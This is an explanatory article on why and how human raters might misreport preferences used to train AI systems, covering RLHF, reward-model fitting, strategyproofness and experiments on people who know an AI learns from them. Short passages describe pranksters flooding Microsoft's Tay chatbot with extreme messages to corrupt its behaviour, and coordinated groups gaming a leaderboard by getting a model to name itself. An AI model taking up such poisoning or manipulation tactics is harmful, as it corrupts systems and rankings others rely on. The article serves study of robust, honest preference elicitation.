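# Eliciting human preferences for AI training without giving people a reason to misreport them

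## Why someone would misreport a preference to a system that learns from it

Preference elicitation for AI training means asking people how an AI system should behave and using their answers to train or instruct it. People may compare two chatbot replies, press a thumbs-down button or vote on a written principle. Developers depend on these answers because nobody can specify in advance everything an open-ended system should do, but most people can recognise a good reply when they see one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the whole approach to this asymmetry in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

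A respondent is anyone whose reported preferences train or instruct an AI system. Respondents often care how the finished system behaves, and sometimes a false answer will bring it closer to what they want than a true one would. A misreport is a report that differs from the respondent's true preference and that they choose for its effect on the outcome, their payment or how they look, so mistakes are not misreports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive labelers alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones. The difference matters because random errors tend to average out as data accumulate, whereas misreports push the result in a direction the respondent chose.

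### How comparisons become a trained model

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people favour in comparisons. It starts with a language model that developers have trained to predict text and then tuned on examples of good answers. The model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, and a rater (a respondent paid by the developer to compare or score outputs) picks the best one. After many thousands of choices, the developer has a dataset of preferred and rejected replies and needs to turn it into scores.

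The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does the conversion. Suppose each reply has a hidden score r. Then the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training runs the formula in reverse. The developer fits a reward model, a learned function that scores outputs, so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. In practice this means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

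log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

which is close to zero when the winner already outscores the loser by a wide margin and grows when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round.

If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the fitted lead is about 1, whether all 100 lean mildly towards A or 73 firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. The reward model estimates a shared opinion from noisy answers in the first case, but resolves a disagreement between raters in the second. Halpern and colleagues argue that reward modelling is then a way of aggregating preferences, with the trade-offs hidden in a statistical fit.

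The last stage changes the policy, which is the trained system's way of choosing a response in each situation. The developer pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies and penalises it for drifting too far from where it began. In the standard form that Halpern and colleagues give, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, starting policy)

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how strongly the scores influence training. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(β × r) and rescales. If two replies start out equally likely and β is 10, a reply that scores 0.1 higher in the reward model gets 73 per cent of the probability, and one that scores 0.3 higher gets 95 per cent. So anyone who can shift the scores slightly may be able to change the model's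 behaviour substantially.

Developers also rarely run the pipeline only once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so a returning rater has more than one chance to influence the result.

### What developers ask people for

Paying people to compare replies is still a large part of the business. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook covering practice into 2026, describes developers buying comparisons from data vendors in weekly batches, with long written instructions for the raters. A contract of about $500,000 counts as small. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer a reply on a graded scale, and developers then typically reduce the mark to a winner and a loser. Ordinary users also contribute when an application shows them two replies side by side or offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down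 buttons. Some developers train on these answers, while others use them only to evaluate models. AI models also supply some of the feedback, but outsiders do not know how much.

Developers can also write down the desired behaviour. In constitutional AI, as Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, people draw up a list of principles, and a model applies them to generate the training comparisons. Company staff may write the principles. OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar company document that sets out intended behaviour, although Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that outsiders largely cannot audit how preference data affects what the model does. Developers can also put candidate principles to the public in surveys and votes, and Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI as an early case. A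 constitution made this way still aggregates many people's preferences, so people still have an incentive to misreport, now about which principles they favour.

Whether a rater's answer is truthful depends on the job the developer has given them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three jobs. A rater may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers had no time to consider, supply evidence about some fact (including what the community thinks), or speak with authority as a representative of the public. A rater hired to apply company guidelines can accurately mark down a reply they personally like, but a representative asked which reply they prefer would be misreporting if they did so to influence the outcome. Most of the theory of truthful elicitation concerns people in the representative's position, whose own preferences the developer wants to know.

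### The basic definitions

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to set rules so that self-interested people reveal what they know. A mechanism is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. In an auction, it turns bids into a winner and a price. In RLHF, the mechanism is the entire pipeline that turns labels into a policy.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the other definitions for this case. Each of k labelers has a private reward function. A labeler's utility from a policy π, written Jᵢ(π) for labeler i, is the reward that π earns on average by that labeler's own function. Social welfare is the average utility:

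W(π) = (J₁(π) + J₂(π) + … + Jₖ(π)) / k

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can ever do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. For RLHF this means that for every labeler i, every dataset the others might submit, and every false reward function that i might imitate,

E[Jᵢ(policy trained on i's true labels)] ≥ E[Jᵢ(policy trained on i's false labels)]

with the others' labels the same on both sides. The E stands for expected value, which the definition needs because Bradley-Terry raters answer with some randomness. A mechanism is approximately strategyproof if the inequality holds after subtracting a stated small amount, ε, from the right-hand side, so that a misreport gains its author at most ε.

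Under this definition, a labeler who lies does so consistently, answering every comparison as a person with different tastes would. Kleine Buening and colleagues deliberately exclude flipping single labels after the fact, since that could amount to correcting one's own noise. The inequality must hold for every dataset the other labelers might submit, so a labeler facing a strategyproof mechanism doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, uses the economists' term for strategyproofness, dominant-strategy incentive compatibility.

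### When the machine serves one person

With a single respondent, the reason to lie disappears, at least in theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The person knows the goal, θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible goal and learns by watching the person act. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's true goal.

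If the person could simply state a goal to the robot, they would gain nothing by lying. Let a(θ) be the robot's best action when the goal is θ. A person whose goal is θ would get a(θ) by stating it, and by definition no other action is worth more to them. Stating some other goal θ′ would produce a(θ′), which could be worth as much to them as a(θ) but not more.

People who teach a robot by acting can benefit from choosing an action that pays less immediately but teaches the robot more accurately. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. First the person makes two items in any mix while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, for a payoff of 1.02. If the robot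 expects people to behave as though alone, it would conclude that θ is below 0.5, guess 0.25 on average, and make 90 staples worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the payoff at this step drops by 0.02 to 1.00, but the robot infers that the two goods matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the staples.

Demonstrating two staples yields 92 × (1 − θ) in total, and demonstrating one of each yields 51, so the mixed demonstration yields more once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, this holds until θ reaches 51/92. A person working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

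Someone who took the demonstration literally would infer a slightly wrong value of θ. But both players gain from the choice, so the remedy is to interpret the demonstration better, and nobody needs deterring. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn goals, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did better on all three of their measures with teaching demonstrations than with ordinary expert ones.

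A robot that ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it can harm an honest person's interests. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a block-building task with two possible target shapes. The shape the person wants requires the next block to go on the side, while under the other shape the block is equally likely to go on the side or on top. If the robot starts with probability b on the right shape and sees a block go on the side, its belief rises to at most 2b / (1 + b), however rational it takes the person to be. Starting from 0.3, it reaches 0.46, so the robot still favors the wrong shape, and no move by the person can change that. A robot that expects its user to choose moves partly for what they convey can exceed this limit. Other researchers have worried that such a robot is more fragile when the user is not trying to teach. Lazarski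 and Fernández Fisac reply that it at least responds more readily to what the user does.

### When several people share the outcome

The one-person argument depends on the robot and the person having the same payoff. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people with different tastes and a robot that maximises the sum of their payoffs. Each person still wants the best outcome for themselves, but the robot now chooses a compromise, so informing it better about your true preference no longer necessarily makes you better off.

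Their real-world case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from the people who tweeted at it. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to mix racist remarks into its replies by sending it many extreme messages. Tay is an imperfect example, since the pranksters may have been getting exactly the entertainment they wanted, and their behaviour looks more like sabotage than exaggeration of a sincere view. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider a subtler possibility, in which labelers systematically tilt their comparisons so that a language model repeats narratives the labelers favour.

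A small example shows the incentive to misreport. Three people share an assistant and must agree how cautious it should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. Each submits a number between 0 and 10, and the system adopts the mean. In the table, all three start by reporting honestly, then take turns revising their numbers. Each picks the number that brings the mean closest to their ideal, given the other two people's current numbers.

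| Who has just revised | Reports | Outcome | Distance from each ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all honest) | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 3, 1, 4 |
| Third person | 2, 4, 10 | 5.33 | 3.33, 1.33, 3.67 |
| First person | 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 | 2.67, 0.67, 4.33 |
| Second person | 0, 2, 10 | 4 | 2, 0, 5 |

The third person gains by overstating, the first understates in reply, and the second, who is nearly satisfied, adjusts their report to make the mean exactly 4. The process stops there. The first person wants a lower outcome but has already reported the minimum, and the third wants a higher one but has already reported the maximum. The process can't stop at any other outcome. If the outcome were below 4, the second and third people would both report 10, making the mean at least 6.67. If it were above 4, the first two would both report 0, making the mean at most 3.33.

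All three reports are now false. A developer who took them at face value would conclude that two people want hardly any caution and one wants the maximum. A developer who knew how everyone was choosing their reports could work out that the second person's ideal is 4, but could learn only whether each of the others' ideals was above or below 4. For example, the first person would have reported 0 whether their ideal was 0 or 3.9.

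Misreporting can leave the group better or worse off, depending on how discomfort is measured. If discomfort is proportional to distance, the total falls from 8 with honest reports to 7 after the gaming, and only the third person, who moved first, loses. If it grows with the square of the distance, the total rises from 26 to 29. For AI training, the damage to the data is probably more serious, because a reward model applies what it learns to unrated prompts and to people who were never asked.

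The two people at the ends need very little information to choose their best reports. Reporting 10 is best for the third person whenever the other two reports add up to 17 or less, and reporting 0 is best for the first person whenever the other two add up to 6 or more. Only the person in the middle has to know the actual numbers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, and a mean is easy to understand. Keeping the rule secret might help a little, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on such ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security. In their version of the example, three evaluators would honestly rate a reply 3, 6 and 6, for a mean of 5, and the first lowers the mean to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median instead would make that move ineffective, though impossibility theorems limit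 how much any such change can achieve.

Each person has less influence on the mean in a larger group. If utility is minus the distance between the mean and a person's true preference, the most anyone can gain by misreporting in a group of three on this scale is 20/9, or about 2.2 points. With 1,000 respondents the most is about 0.01, so the mean is approximately strategyproof with a very small ε. But even a hundredth of a point may be reason enough to misreport when lying has no downside, and if all 1,000 people misreport for that reason, their reports will be about as uninformative as those of the three.

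A rater has less room to exaggerate when comparing two replies than when scoring them on a ten-point scale, because a single comparison doesn't record how strongly the rater prefers one reply. But a rater can still exaggerate over many comparisons. If a rater slightly prefers cautious replies and would honestly pick them 60 per cent of the time, cautious replies get a lead of 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Picking the cautious reply every time makes the reported lead far larger, without any single answer looking false.

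## First step: find out what respondents stand to gain

People misreport for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless against another. Taking the median of everyone's scores, for example, removes much of the reward for exaggerating, but it does nothing about a rater who clicks without reading. So a developer should work out what respondents could gain by misreporting before changing how their answers are combined. In most cases, people misreport to influence how the system behaves, earn more, save effort or look good.

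### Who has which motive

The three people who disagreed about an assistant's caution setting had a stake in its behaviour. So do ordinary users, interest groups that want a chatbot to favour their side, and members of the public who vote on its principles. Employees can also have a stake if their employer asks them to rate a tool that may later monitor or replace them. People with a stake tend to exaggerate how strong their views are. Contract raters usually have less at stake, since most will never notice the difference their labels make, though some hold political views they would like a model to reflect.

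Pay matters mostly to contract raters and crowdworkers, who have reason to give whatever answer the payment rule rewards. If a bonus depends on agreeing with other raters, they will pick the reply they expect to be popular. Some lie before the rating begins. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites earlier findings that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, falsely claim experience, devices or demographic traits to get better-paid work. If a developer wants nurses' opinions, answers from people who only claim to be nurses will mislead it, even if those people compare the replies honestly.

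Saving effort tempts anyone for whom an honest answer takes longer than a careless one. Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per comparison. Reading both replies properly takes three minutes, which works out at $10 an hour, while picking one at random takes 15 seconds, which works out at $120. If the developer secretly knows the right answer to one comparison in 20, each random click has only a 2.5 per cent chance of failing a check. Unpaid users who just want to dismiss a side-by-side comparison face a similar temptation. A random click may happen to match what the person would have chosen after reading, but they are still passing off a guess as a judgment. (Someone who reads carefully and turns out to have no settled preference is a different problem.)

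People want to look good when they think someone will see their answers. Examples include employees whose manager reads the results, survey respondents talking to an interviewer, and raters whose work a vendor reviews. They give the answer they expect others to approve of, and may choose the polite reply when they privately prefer the blunt one.

These motives affect the data differently. Suppose 73 per cent of raters prefer reply A to reply B, which gives A a Bradley-Terry lead of about 1. The table shows what happens if a random fifth of the raters act on one of the motives instead of reporting their real preference.

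| Motive | What a fifth of the raters do | Recorded split, A to B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answer honestly | 73 to 27 | 0.99 |
| Stake in the outcome | Always pick B, which suits their cause | 58 to 42 | 0.34 |
| Pay for agreeing with others | Always pick A, which they expect to be popular | 78 to 22 | 1.29 |
| Saving effort | Pick at random | 68 to 32 | 0.77 |
| Looking good | Always pick B, which sounds more respectable | 58 to 42 | 0.34 |

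Random clicking shrinks A's lead but can't put B ahead, however many raters do it. Collecting more data won't restore the lead if the same share of raters keep clicking at random. But raters who always pick B reverse the result once they make up about 32 per cent of all raters.

The rows for a stake and for looking good are identical, so a developer can't tell from the labels alone which motive is at work. The developer also has to consider whether respondents will use the system, how their pay depends on their answers, who can see those answers and how long an honest one takes. Even then, the same behaviour can have more than one explanation. For example, weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, a tendency known as "wet bias". Hao and Duan explain this as an attempt to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast, but a forecaster who expects more complaints about surprise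 rain than about surprise sunshine would overstate it too. Changing how the platform weights forecasts might address the first motive but would do little about the second.

### Sabotage and honest mistakes

A saboteur wants the system to fail, or to do something its developer would never accept. The pranksters who corrupted Tay are the usual example, since Microsoft wanted the chatbot to imitate a normal person. But Fickinger and colleagues compare the pranksters' extreme messages to exaggerating a preference to shift a compromise.

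A strategyproof mechanism probably wouldn't have protected Tay. It gives people no reason to hide what they want, so someone who truly wants a racist chatbot would say so. It also does little to help if one person can open a hundred accounts, because the definition of strategyproofness assumes a fixed set of respondents. Sabotage calls for security measures, such as identity checks, limits on how much each account can contribute and a refusal to train on some material.

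Public leaderboards that rank models by visitors' votes need similar protection. They usually hide which model wrote which reply, but a coordinated group that can recognise a model's style, or get it to name itself, could vote for it repeatedly. The operator has to stop the group whether it sincerely thinks the model is best or wants to discredit the ranking.

One way to tell a strategic misreport from a mistake, such as a tired rater misreading a reply, is to ask whether the answer would change if it no longer affected the outcome, the respondent's pay or their reputation. A strategic answer would change, but a mistake generally wouldn't. The test can miss people who misreport even though honesty is their best strategy. Nobody can run it on a single past answer, but an experimenter can run it on groups by telling some people that a system will learn from their choices and saying nothing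 to the others.

### How people behave when a system learns from them

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, did something close to this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed 657. They told half of them to expect personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was meant to find out what the general population likes. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so differences between the groups had to come from what people believed.

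Participants who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered. Expecting personal recommendations added 3.6 ratings per person and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song. These differences are hard to explain entirely by people doing what the experimenters seemed to want. The message about listening time didn't mention likes, yet people who read it gave 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than people who received no information. Expecting recommendations also added 4.7 ratings per person among frequent Spotify users, who presumably care more about recommendations, but only 1.5 among the others.

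Pressing "like" more often isn't lying, and much of it is probably teaching, because the listener and the recommender both want good recommendations. Someone teaches a robot in the same way when they make one paperclip and one staple to show that they value both. The follow-up survey has clearer examples of false reports. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear similar ones. Another said they sometimes like a song but don't press the button, for fear of filling their feed with similar artists. A system that took either person literally would misjudge whether they liked the song.

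Cen and colleagues estimate that 47 per cent of participants behave strategically on the platforms they normally use, but I wouldn't rely on that number.

The survey question was leading because it asked whether people "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. ChatGPT classified the free-text answers, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points over ten sessions.

A listener mostly shapes their own recommendations, whereas a rater helps train a system that other people will use. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied a situation closer to the rater's, using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their responses would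 train an AI they would encounter in a later session. They rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people who were told nothing about training.

They could have been rejecting low offers to get better ones for themselves later. So a second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group whose responses would train an AI that only other people would face. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, and Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two training groups.

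Acting on principle cost very little, however, because only one round in 24 counted and it paid 5 per cent of the stated amount. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 0.6 cents on average. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round. The picture was a reminder of the training, but it may also have made them feel watched and led some of them to try to look fair.

Their later paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), covers five experiments. People who had trained an AI went on behaving the same way in a later session, after learning that their responses would no longer train anything. Someone who was rejecting offers only to influence the AI would have stopped, so strategy alone doesn't easily explain the result. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. *Humans change their own behavior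 when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and that the researchers didn't ask about motives. In that article, Kool suggests that people may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking about the future.

The training groups' responses would mislead a developer trying to predict how people react to ordinary offers, but they might be better than the control group's for working out how an AI ought to divide money.

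Telling people about training may have little effect if they don't take it in. In two further experiments, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) let some participants choose whether to allow training and whether to read how their data would be used. Most agreed to the training and most skipped the explanation. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. The readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with, which would explain part of the gap between the groups. Either way, a dataset collected with a consent form may mix two groups who behave differently.

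### When the training affects other people

People don't always behave differently when they know their data will affect strangers. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, had 161 people from a Frankfurt university's student pool each make 30 choices between two ways of splitting money with a partner. An algorithm trained on those choices then made a 31st, also for real money. Everyone knew about the training, so the experiment tested whether people chose differently depending on whom it affected. They took the more selfish option 70.3 per cent of the time when the algorithm decided only for their own pair, and 71.1 per cent when their data would also help it decide for a future pair. With 34 people in each of these two groups, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 percentage points to a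 rise of about 9.

People did change their behaviour when the training could later lower their own pay. Klockmann and colleagues promised two more groups a payment based on the future pair's earnings. When the payment always followed the future decision-maker's share, people chose selfishly 73.0 per cent of the time. When it had an even chance of following the receiver's share instead, they did so 58.7 per cent of the time. Money explains some of the fall, since a purely selfish person should now give the receiver's earnings a weight of 0.1. But the estimated weight rose by more than that: 0.16 when the decision-maker was ahead of the receiver and 0.29 when behind.

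In a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) varied how much each person's data counted. People who supplied all the training data chose less selfishly than people who shared the job with one other person or with 99 others. Those who supplied all the data for an algorithm that decided only for a different pair behaved much like those training one for their own pair. Klockmann and colleagues therefore attributed the greater selfishness in the shared conditions to a weaker feeling of responsibility. If the same holds for raters, a larger pool reduces what each person gains by misreporting but may also make each person feel less responsible for the result.

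In both experiments the choices paid real money as well as training the algorithm, so people who chose selfishly may just have wanted the money. A rater comparing two chatbot replies doesn't directly earn more by picking one over the other.

### How common misreporting is in developers' data

None of these experiments measured how often people misreport in the preference data that developers use to train language models. The results could overstate the problem, since listeners can see their likes change their own recommendations, while one rater's labels are mixed with thousands of others. They could also understate it, since an organised interest group may have far more at stake than a few cents. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Outsiders largely can't audit developers' data, so the rate of misreporting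 may be unmeasured or known only inside the companies.

A developer could estimate it with a version of the music experiment. Some labels are used only for evaluation, so the developer could randomly assign raters to label the same pairs either for training or for evaluation, tell them truthfully which, and compare the answers. Suppose everyone answers honestly for evaluation and splits 73 to 27 in favour of A, but a fifth of the raters always pick B when the labels train the model. With one comparison per rater, about 160 raters in each group would give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If that fifth instead clicked at random only in the training group, the developer would need about 1,500 raters per group. The comparison would not detect raters who click at random in both groups, or people who want to influence the evaluation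 just as much as the training.

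## Second step: test whether the training method can be gamed

A developer who knows that respondents have a stake in the result can check whether the training method would reward them for lying. The check needs no human subjects. The developer invents respondents and their preferences, works out what the method produces when they all report honestly, and then looks for a false report that would leave one of them better off.

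### How to run the test

1. Give everyone a true preference, and fix the reports of everyone except one person.
2. Search that person's possible reports for the one that leads to the outcome they truly like best.
3. Subtract the utility they would have got by reporting honestly.
4. Work out how the false report changes everyone else's true utility.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* calls the result of step 3 regret:

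regret = (true utility from the best possible report) − (true utility from the honest report)

A strategyproof method has zero regret in every case, so a single example with positive regret proves that people can game the method. Finding none in a hundred examples doesn't prove the method is strategyproof, because an untested case could still have positive regret. The search in step 2 can also stop at a mediocre lie and miss a better one. According to the same review, this has made some mechanisms look safe until someone searched harder.

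Once the tester holds everyone else's reports fixed, each report a person could make leads to a definite outcome, so the person is in effect choosing from a menu of outcomes. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a method is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each person their favourite item from a menu they can't alter. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an outcome's features. The tester checks whether reporting honestly gets the person their favourite item on the menu.

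Regret is measured in each person's own units, which makes it hard to compare between people. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) divides the gain from lying by the gap between the person's best and worst options. A result of 1 means that lying moved the person from their worst option to their best.

### Maximising welfare over learned rewards

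One way to serve several people is to learn a separate reward function for each rater and choose the policy with the highest average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined a method of this kind called Pessimistic Social Welfare, which uses cautious estimates where data are scarce. With plenty of data, the caution stops mattering, and the method picks the action with the highest total reported reward.

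Their counterexample has two actions and two raters. Suppose the actions are two replies an assistant can give. Reply a is fairly detailed and fairly warm, with (detail, warmth) features of (1/2, 1/2). Reply b is more detailed but cold, with features of (3/4, 0). Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A reply's value to a rater is the sum of each feature times the rater's weight for it.

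| Reply | True value to rater 1 | True value to rater 2 | Total if both are honest | Total if rater 1 reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, the choice switches from a to b and rater 1's utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. That is a regret of 1/4, or 1 on the scale used by Holliday and colleagues. Rater 2's utility falls from 1/2 to 0, and average welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

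Rater 1 could make b win by switching only about seven answers in every hundred. Rater 1's true lead for b is 1/4, so under the Bradley-Terry formula an honest rater 1 picks b over a 56 per cent of the time. Rater 2's lead for a is 1/2, so b wins once rater 1's reported lead for b exceeds 1/2, which requires picking b slightly more than 62 per cent of the time.

Rescaling everyone's weight vector to the same length wouldn't prevent this misreporting. The report (0.6, −0.8) has the same length as the honest report (1, 0), and it makes the totals 0.4 for a and 0.45 for b.

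Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, with numbers filled in, ten raters care only about feature 1, each with a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about feature 2, with a weight of 1, and nobody cares about feature 3. Action a has almost exactly one unit of feature 1 and nothing else. Action b has 0.01 units of feature 2 and very slightly more of feature 3 than a has of feature 1. With honest reports, a wins by about 1 to 0.01. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about feature 3, b wins narrowly. That rater gains 0.01, and total welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings total welfare as close to zero as you like.

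This is a worst case, and it requires that one rater can report a preference as strong as the other ten raters' combined. If each of the ten had a weight of 1, a's total would be about 10, and a rater limited to a weight of 1 couldn't overturn it. The liar also needs a feature that nobody cares about and that b has a lot of.

Giving the method a different goal doesn't necessarily stop raters from gaining by misreporting. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that is best for the worst-off rater. Its counterexample uses the same replies and the same rater 1, but gives rater 2 weights (1/2, 1/2). Reply a is worth 1/2 to both raters. Reply b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2, so the method picks a. If rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method switches to b. Rater 1 gains 1/4 and rater 2 loses 1/8. Average welfare rises from 0.5 to 0.56, but the welfare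 of the worst-off rater, which the method was supposed to maximise, falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

If the system can also choose between replies at random, (1, −1) is no longer rater 1's best lie. With that report, the method would pick b four times in seven, which is worth 0.64 to rater 1 on average, while the milder report (1/2, −1/2) gets b every time. A tester who stopped searching at (1, −1) would estimate regret at 0.14 when it is 0.25.

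These examples assume that the developer estimates each rater's reported weights almost perfectly, and that rater 1 knows the features, the rule and what rater 2 will report. Under welfare maximisation, not knowing rater 2's report makes little difference. If a rater can raise the reported score of their favourite action without changing any other score, exaggerating either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to their favourite, whatever anyone else reports. Rater 1 could therefore claim an overwhelming preference for b.

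The examples also leave out the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy gives each reply some probability, so a lie shifts those probabilities instead of flipping the choice. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 10, reporting (1, −1) raises b's probability from 22 to 78 per cent and rater 1's expected utility from 0.56 to 0.69. The gain is smaller than without the penalty, but now even an exaggeration too slight to make b the more likely reply raises rater 1's expected utility slightly.

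None of this is enough to reject a method, because Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof alternative can greatly reduce welfare in the worst case.

### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Standard RLHF fits a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the resulting scores rank the options as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every other option they rank below it. Holliday and colleagues mention that Borda said he intended the rule only for honest people.

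The proof rests on what happens when the fit is as good as possible. For every option a, the scores r then satisfy

sum over other options c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over other options c of (share of raters who prefer a to c)

where σ(x) is the Bradley-Terry win probability for a lead of x. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a really gets. If the model predicted too few, raising a's score would improve the fit.

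Suppose a ends up with a higher score than b. The model then predicts that a does better than b against every third option and beats b more than half the time. So a has more predicted wins in total and, because predicted and actual wins match, more actual wins too. An option's actual wins against all the others are the same as its Borda points.

People can game a Borda count by ranking a strong rival below options they like less, a tactic called burying. Suppose five raters rank four replies from best to worst. Three prefer the order a, b, c, d, and two prefer b, a, c, d. If everyone reports honestly, a wins 13 points to 12. If one of the two who prefer b reports b, c, d, a instead, a loses two points and b wins 12 to 11.

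| Reply | Everyone honest | One supporter of b buries a | Everyone buries their rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| b | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| c | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The liar already ranks b first, so lying about b can't help it. They lie only when a is compared with c or d, and three of the five raters still prefer a to b when asked directly. The lies turn a's lead of 0.41 over b in the fitted reward model into a lead of about 0.30 for b. (In the honest case d never wins a comparison, so the fit needs a light penalty on extreme scores to keep d's score from falling without limit. The ordering result still holds with the penalty.) If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 10, the trained policy goes from giving a 58 times as often as b to giving b about 20 times as often as a.

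The last column shows what happens if all five raters try this. The three whose favorite is a submit the ranking a, c, d, b, and the two whose favorite is b submit b, c, d, a. Option c then wins, although all five actually rank it third. The test would miss this outcome because it holds the other raters' reports fixed. A developer who expects many people to lie should also let everyone revise their reports in turn, as in the earlier example of the caution setting.

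Step 4 is harder here because comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. If each rater's four replies are evenly spaced in value, the lie slightly lowers the group's total welfare. But if the three barely prefer a and the two badly want b, the lie raises it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that no amount of comparison data can settle such questions in general. Suppose half the raters would gain 3 from switching to another reply and half would lose 1, or half would gain 1 and half would lose 3. Raters split 50 to 50 in both cases, but switching helps on average in the first and hurts in the second. A tester can measure the harm only because they made up the true utilities, and they should try several sets.

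The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give each option any score. The choice of pairs matters most for gaming. If the developer compared only a with b, burying would have no effect. The penalty for drifting from the starting model matters too. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, equate RLHF with the Borda winner only when there is no such penalty. With a penalty, if the starting model almost never writes b, the trained model may not write it often even when b tops the reward model's ranking. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that pooled training can even be strategyproof, under some further conditions, when the trained model reproduces the raters' mix of answers instead of maximizing the score.

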